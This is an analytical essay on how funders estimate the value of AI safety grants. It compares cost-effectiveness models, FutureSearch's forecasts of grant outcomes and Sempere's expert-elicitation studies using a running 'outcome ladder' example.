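In a Rethink Priorities example where the donor cares about people in the distant future, an AI fund scores 1.10 × 10^30 if the donor is neutral about risk and −2.71 × 10^31 with the sceptical weights. GiveWell's score falls only from 20,024 to 19,796.

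The AI fund's two scores suggest that large possible benefits and harms nearly cancel. If the sceptical weights remove almost all the value of the best results, those results contribute about 2.8 × 10^31 and everything else about −2.7 × 10^31. In that case, harms about 4% larger would make the risk-neutral score negative too. It would be more useful for a funder to know which of the fund's activities might do harm than to know the total, but the walkthrough doesn't show this because it gives the scores without deriving them.

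The model still leaves out most byproducts. Rethink Priorities' *Frequently asked questions* lists "flow-through effects", meaning a project's indirect or later effects, among the exclusions, and says that adding them is a priority for later in 2026. The model also excludes work aimed at increasing the number of people in a field or improving decisions about where to give. Trained researchers are the main product of that field-building work, and negative results are useful largely because they improve such decisions. The AI fund's estimate may still include some of these benefits, but the model doesn't account for them separately.

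The model also doesn't fully capture how donors, funds and grant recipients affect one another. Rethink Priorities thinks this may be especially important for AI, where several groups try to influence policy in the same countries and one group's mistake could harm the others. It chose funds that keep in touch with other funders, which should reduce overlap, but it lacks data on what each funder would have done without the others.

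According to its methodology, all inputs are probability distributions, but according to its FAQ, most are currently single estimates. The FAQ may be referring to the settings that donors choose, not to the simulations of each fund. The difference matters because a single estimate can't show whether an input such as the AI multiplier tends to be low in the same worlds where the fund's projects fail.

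### Why the models are simple

Simple models have practical advantages. The Center for AI Safety wanted its models to inform decisions rather than determine them, and the number of students in a programme is much easier to check than a change in extinction risk. Rethink Priorities made its 2023 inputs independent partly because nobody had proposed specific links between them. It also warned that putting a distribution on something unknown can create false confidence, because the choice of distribution is often arbitrary. An outcome ladder with invented probabilities carries the same risk.

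In the replies to Trazzi, Dickens said that any AI safety estimate would need made-up inputs, and that readers would disagree about them and changing them would greatly change the result. He still thought such estimates were underrated. Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at Open Philanthropy, added that the estimates become outdated quickly. Interest in a subject such as mechanistic interpretability can rise and fall within a few years, while some of the studies GiveWell uses took longer to complete.

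If two reasonable people disagree by a factor of a thousand about a research topic's relevance, correcting for a 20% overlap between tools and researchers won't settle whether to fund it. But a funder choosing between two projects on the same topic can often ignore that disagreement, because it affects both projects equally. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* shows a similar pattern, in which changing the discount rate has a large effect on each programme's estimated value but usually a small effect on their ranking.

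When two moonshots have similar goals and chances of success, byproducts may be the main difference between them. One team might release general software and publish its failures, while the other keeps everything private. If a model includes only the value of success, the two projects will score about the same. A rough outcome ladder would be more useful for choosing between them than a better estimate of how many people will live in the next thousand years.

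Neel Nanda suggested publishing estimates that depend on stated assumptions, so that readers with different views can each find a useful figure. The running example gives two such estimates, 3.23 points if partial progress is valuable and about 2.2 on the threshold view. Open Philanthropy's 2016 explanation of its grant to MIRI covers more byproducts than any of the models do, but it gives no numbers, so readers can't tell how much each one contributed to the decision.

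None of the five models below passes all six tests.

| Question | Rethink Priorities, 2023 | Center for AI Safety, 2023 | Logarithmic career model | Hazem, 2026 | Rethink Priorities, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two outcomes? | Yes: full value, none or harm | No: average research years | Smooth returns, but no separate project outcomes | No: one average | Yes: a distribution for each fund |
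| Lists byproducts? | No | Only researchers, as the main product | Only researchers, as the main product | Only researchers, as the main product | No |
| Avoids overlap? | Yes within a project, by using one total | Partly: not between programmes | Yes within a career, by using one total | Yes within a career, by using one total | Partly: not between funders or grants |
| Allows for dependence? | Mostly no | Partly: estimates ability given a research career | No | Partly: the AGI date changes several inputs | Partly: leaves out many interactions |
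| Allows for obsolescence? | Only a time limit on the change in risk | No: discounts later work, not ageing results | No | Only by ending all value at AGI | Partly: by fund and period, not by byproduct |
| Values negative results? | Not for AI safety | No | No | No | No separate value |

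## Forecasts and expert judgements of partial outcomes

The published models leave out most partial outcomes, so an evaluator who wants to include them needs numbers from elsewhere. Forecasters can estimate how likely a partial outcome is if someone could later check whether it happened. Experts can try to judge the outcome's value, but nobody can check their answers in the same way.

### Writing a question with a checkable answer

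In the running example, a project reaches the "reusable byproducts only" rung if outsiders use its tools or concepts. Two careful people could disagree about whether this had happened, because it is unclear whether a citation counts as use or a former colleague as an outsider. Such vagueness is common. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, found that people often stated forecasts of ten years or more too imprecisely to judge later. A checkable question must specify who has to do what by when, and which of the project's work counts.

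FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* describes how the company, which sells AI forecasts, wrote such questions for 18 open AI safety proposals in 2026. The general question was whether a named outsider would take a costly, publicly documented action by the end of 2028 that relied on the project's new work, and each proposal got its own version. For AI Safety Camp, where newcomers do research part-time, a yes answer requires recognised safety groups to build on or fund the camp's results on two separate occasions, and hiring a participant doesn't count.

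Strictly worded questions have clear answers but miss some outcomes. According to FutureSearch, many AI developers already use Transluce's tools privately, but private use wouldn't count. Excluding hires also means that AI Safety Camp gets no credit for the researchers it trains, who may be its most valuable byproduct. FutureSearch dropped some proposals, such as a community space, because no question of this form suited them.

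### What difference the money makes

A donation pays for an increase in the probability of success, so a high probability alone isn't enough reason to donate. FutureSearch gave the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism a 78% chance of reaching its outcome with no donation and 81% with the full amount the center wanted. It gave the campaign group ControlAI a 39% chance with no donation and 70% with the full amount.

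Comparing funded projects with rejected ones doesn't show how much a grant raises the chance of success. Suppose strong proposals succeed 50% of the time with a grant and 40% without, while weak ones succeed 20% of the time with a grant and 10% without. If a funder supports only the strong ones, the funded projects succeed 50% of the time and the rejected ones 10%. The gap is 40 percentage points, even though a grant raises the chance of success by only 10 points for either kind of proposal.

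FutureSearch therefore told its forecaster to estimate what the donation would cause. The forecaster researched each proposal's three donation amounts together, so that, according to FutureSearch's *Forecast a Decision*, the gaps between the forecasts "price the money". The results for three research proposals were:

| Proposal | Full amount | No donation | Partial donation | Full donation | Gain | Cost per expected extra success |
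|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abram Demski, tiling agents | $144,000 | 22% | 28% for $50,000 | 33% | 11 points of probability | $1.3 million |
| Thane Ruthenis, world models | $200,000 | 21% | 29% for $50,000 | 34% | 13 points of probability | $1.5 million |
| Timaeus | $589,000 | 46% | 47% for $150,000 | 49% | 3 points of probability | $20 million |

The last column divides the full amount by the gain. The "points of probability" here are percentage points, not the running example's unit of risk. Readers can't use these prices to rank the three proposals, because each defines success differently. Demski needs two safety groups to adopt his research, Ruthenis needs one recognised group to adopt his, and Timaeus needs two unaffiliated groups to use or extend its methods.

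Timaeus has by far the highest chance of success, but the donation raises that chance the least. Timaeus has merged into Resolution, a new and much larger alignment nonprofit, so its research no longer depends on this donation. For Ruthenis, the first $50,000 adds 8 percentage points to the chance of success, and the next $150,000 adds only 5.

"No donation" means only that this donor gives nothing. Demski already had funding through 2026, Ruthenis had raised about $52,000, and other funders might step in. FutureSearch lets a donor tell the forecaster that nobody else will fund the project, but it made the published forecasts without any information about the donor. A donor who knows that a project has no other source of money should expect a larger gain.

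### How accurate such forecasts are

None of the 18 questions will resolve before the end of 2028, unless an outcome happens early. Even after they resolve, each project will have received only one of the three amounts, so the results can't show what another amount would have achieved. To test the gains, a funder would have to choose at random which of many similar projects to support.

FutureSearch says its forecaster has beaten all leading off-the-shelf AI agents on thousands of other questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, from July 2026, offers some outside support for this confidence. It judged that the best AI forecasters were too close to the best human ones to tell apart on questions such as who will win an election, but found much less evidence about long-term or very unusual events. Adoption of an alignment method within 29 months would be an unusual event,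 though not a long-term one.

FutureSearch also gave three of its questions to an ordinary AI agent, Claude Code. For Transluce, the agent's forecast without a donation was 25%, close to FutureSearch's 21%. Its forecast for ControlAI was higher than FutureSearch's, at 55% against 39%, partly because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters. For GPAI Policy Lab, which wants to build tools for proving how an AI model was trained, the agent forecast 28% and FutureSearch 11%. The agent had found favourable evidence that FutureSearch's forecaster missed, including that the lab's head advises the EU on enforcing its AI law. The 17-point gap between these two forecasts is slightly larger than the 16 points that FutureSearch expected $2.47 million to add.

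Human grantmakers have a longer record. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, examined forecasts by Open Philanthropy's staff about their own grants in every field, including vaccines and hen welfare. The staff had made 2,850 forecasts and scored 743 as true or false. The forecasts were generally well calibrated, meaning that events given a 40% chance happened about 40% of the time. The main exception was events given a chance above 90%, which happened only slightly more than half the time, but there were only eight of them.

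Well-calibrated forecasts can still fail to separate good projects from bad ones. If half of all grants reach their goal, someone who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone choose between grants. The Brier score measures both qualities by averaging (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better, and always saying 50% gives 0.25. Open Philanthropy's staff had a Brier score of 0.217. Most spent only seconds or minutes on a forecast. They usually scored their own forecasts, so the true figure could be worse.

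For an outcome ladder, this record supports moderate probabilities better than small ones. Among forecasts of 10% or less, the average forecast was 6%, but 12% of the events happened. This doesn't justify doubling the running example's 5% chance of full success, because the events were mostly ordinary milestones. An evaluator would also need the results of several hundred moonshots to distinguish a 5% chance from a 2% chance, a difference worth more than a full point in the running example.

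### Letting forecasts choose the projects

In 2025 the AI safety start-up Geodesic used forecasts of partial outcomes to choose alignment projects for a training programme in Cambridge. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) invited anyone to bet on nine proposals. The bets covered five outcomes if a project went ahead: whether it would produce a paper within nine months, whether a leading conference would accept the paper, whether the paper would get ten citations within a year, and two concerning how many votes a post about the project would get on the forum LessWrong. Geodesic ran the proposal with the highest average forecast in each of three groups and cancelled the bets on the rest.

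A commenter noticed a flaw in the averaging. Suppose project A has an 80% chance of producing a paper, which would then have a 50% chance of acceptance and a 50% chance of ten citations. Project B has a 20% chance of producing a paper, but that paper would be certain to achieve both. B wins with an average of 73% against A's 60%, although A is twice as likely to produce an accepted paper (40% against 20%). Geodesic agreed that B would win but thought such cases unlikely, and preferred a rule that anyone could follow at a glance. An outcome ladder avoids the problem because it uses the probability of ending on each rung, not the probability of reaching a higher rung given a lower one.

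Another commenter worried that if people often chose research by forum votes, researchers would start writing to win votes. Geodesic replied that its researchers gained nothing extra from the votes, which is a reasonable answer for one small experiment. The risk would be greater if a large funder paid for predicted votes or citations every year.

### Adoption without a reduction in risk

FutureSearch treats adoption as a proxy for impact because impact is hard to measure. This is reasonable for a first filter, since a tool that nobody uses can't prevent an accident. But adoption by two groups doesn't measure how much the tool reduces risk. The groups might use it to find a dangerous fault, or only to write a paper that nobody acts on.

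The running example's funder pays at most $3 million per point of risk, so Demski's $144,000 would have to buy at least 0.048 points. If the whole benefit came from raising the chance of adoption by 11 percentage points, adoption would have to be worth about 0.44 points. The same calculation gives about 0.51 points for Ruthenis and 6.5 for Timaeus. We can't tell from the forecasts whether any of these values is realistic.

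Demski studies when an AI system that can rewrite itself would choose to keep a property such as a safety constraint. In Manifund's *Understanding Trust*, he writes that progress has been slow and that research this abstract often takes decades to reach a concrete application. Two safety groups could adopt his work by 2028 and still be decades from using it in a real system, so adoption alone would not show how valuable the work is. He also promised mentoring, recorded lectures and essays, and four students from AI Safety Camp have already helped him improve a paper. Most of these byproducts could appear without changing the answer to FutureSearch's question.

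Adoption also depends on what other researchers think of the work, and they can all be wrong at once. Ruby (2024), in *How do we know that "good research" is good?*, describes two ways to recognise good research: seeing that it works, which is better, and relying on other researchers' judgement. Ruby thinks only the second is available for aligning superintelligent AI. Sparse autoencoders would have easily passed an adoption test in 2024, the year before Google DeepMind's team reported that a simpler method was better at detecting harmful requests.

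### Asking experts for values

If adoption is a poor measure of value, a funder could ask experts about value directly, which ordinary grant review often doesn't do. Wu and Dworkin (2023) point out in *Expected Utility Forecasting for Science Funding* that common ways of reviewing proposals never state what the reviewer is trying to maximise.

Sempere (2022), in *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants*, asked six researchers to value nine grants about four years after Open Philanthropy made them. The researchers compared what each grant had achieved with what would have happened without it. They gave relative values, such as "grant A is 2 to 10 times as valuable as grant B", so they didn't need to agree on a unit.

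Five of the judges estimated the value of grants using two methods. In one, an app showed them pairs of grants and asked how many times as valuable one was as the other. In the other, they compared each grant with a typical grant of its kind, and then compared the typical grants with a year of Paul Christiano's work. They gave each estimate as a range they were 90% sure contained the answer. In 19 of 45 cases, a judge's two ranges for the same grant didn't overlap.

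The judges then discussed the grants for an hour and estimated again. This time their ranges mostly overlapped. For one grant, all six ranges overlapped, but only between 48 and 54 on a scale where the grants' values added up to roughly 100. One judge's range for that grant ran from 0.1 to 1,000, and another's included negative values. Sempere considers the agreement weak evidence of accuracy, because the judges may have learned from each other or given in to social pressure. He also thinks most of the ranges were too narrow.

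The judges agreed more about the overall pattern. Many gave one grant most of the value, and they widely considered several others close to worthless. A funder could use this pattern to decide which grants to study further, with roughly three to five hours of work per grant.

An earlier study, Sempere's *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, found the same mixture. Six researchers compared 15 pieces of research, from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. Their rankings were fairly similar, but one researcher thought the best piece was about 100,000 times as valuable as the worst, while another put the ratio at about 4 trillion. One researcher's comparisons implied that one work was 400 times as valuable as another, yet he said 33 times when asked to compare the two directly.

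Relative values still have to be converted into points. One judge in the 2022 experiment guessed that a year of Christiano's work reduces existential risk by 0.03%, which is 3 points if it means percentage points. Sempere also tried a direct estimate for GovAI, the group behind one of the nine grants. He supposed a 12% chance of AGI before 2030, a 30% chance that it is built in Britain if so, and a 90% chance that DeepMind is then the builder. He also supposed that GovAI would then raise the chance that things go well from 50% to 55%. Multiplying 0.12 × 0.30 × 0.90 × 0.05 gives about 16 points. Sempere reports 8.1, which is the result of also multiplying by the 50%, although the 5-percentage-point increase already accounts for it. When he replaced the single numbers with ranges, he got 52.

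### Scoring every grant afterwards

A funder can also review a complete list of past grants, which avoids the bias towards projects that people remember. In *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, Sempere (2021) reviewed 23 grants on his own, using mainly public information. The grants came from a fund that supports speculative projects and were at least two years old, but not all of them paid for alignment research. He left out five others because of conflicts of interest.

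| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

Sempere describes this as a success rate of 30 to 40%. His table gives 41% by money but 48% by number of grants (11 of 23). Excluding the six grants with very little information raises the rate by number to 65%. Counting all six as failures would be too harsh, because when Sempere followed up on some grants, he discovered work that was unpublished or hard to find.

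These categories also measure success against expectations, so a modest project can score higher than an ambitious one that achieved more. Robert Miles, who makes videos about alignment, did better than expected because his average views grew from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere notes that the videos' value probably depends on whether they produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is still uncertain. He kept most of his assessments private to protect the grantees, so outsiders can't regrade the grants on a scale of their own.

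### Putting the judgements on the ladder

A forecast that outsiders will use a project's work usually includes the cases where the project also reaches its main goal, so the evaluator has to subtract the chance of the higher rungs. In the running example, subtracting the higher rungs' 15% from the forecast of 55% leaves 40% for the "reusable byproducts only" rung. When several people forecast, it is safer to collect their forecasts before discussion and then shrink the average towards the record of similar projects.

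If a forecaster lowered the 55% to 45% and left the higher rungs unchanged, the rung's probability would fall from 40% to 30%, its contribution from 0.25 points to 0.19, and the project's total from 3.23 points to 3.17. The cost per point would rise only slightly, from $3.1 million to $3.2 million.

Suppose the probability stays at 40%, but the experts disagree about the rung's value by a factor of ten in each direction, which is modest compared with the disagreements in Sempere's studies. The rung then contributes between 0.025 and 2.5 points, and the project's total ranges from 3.0 to 5.5. A point therefore costs between $1.8 million and $3.3 million, so the funder with a limit of $3 million would support the project under the highest estimate of the rung's value and reject it under the lowest.
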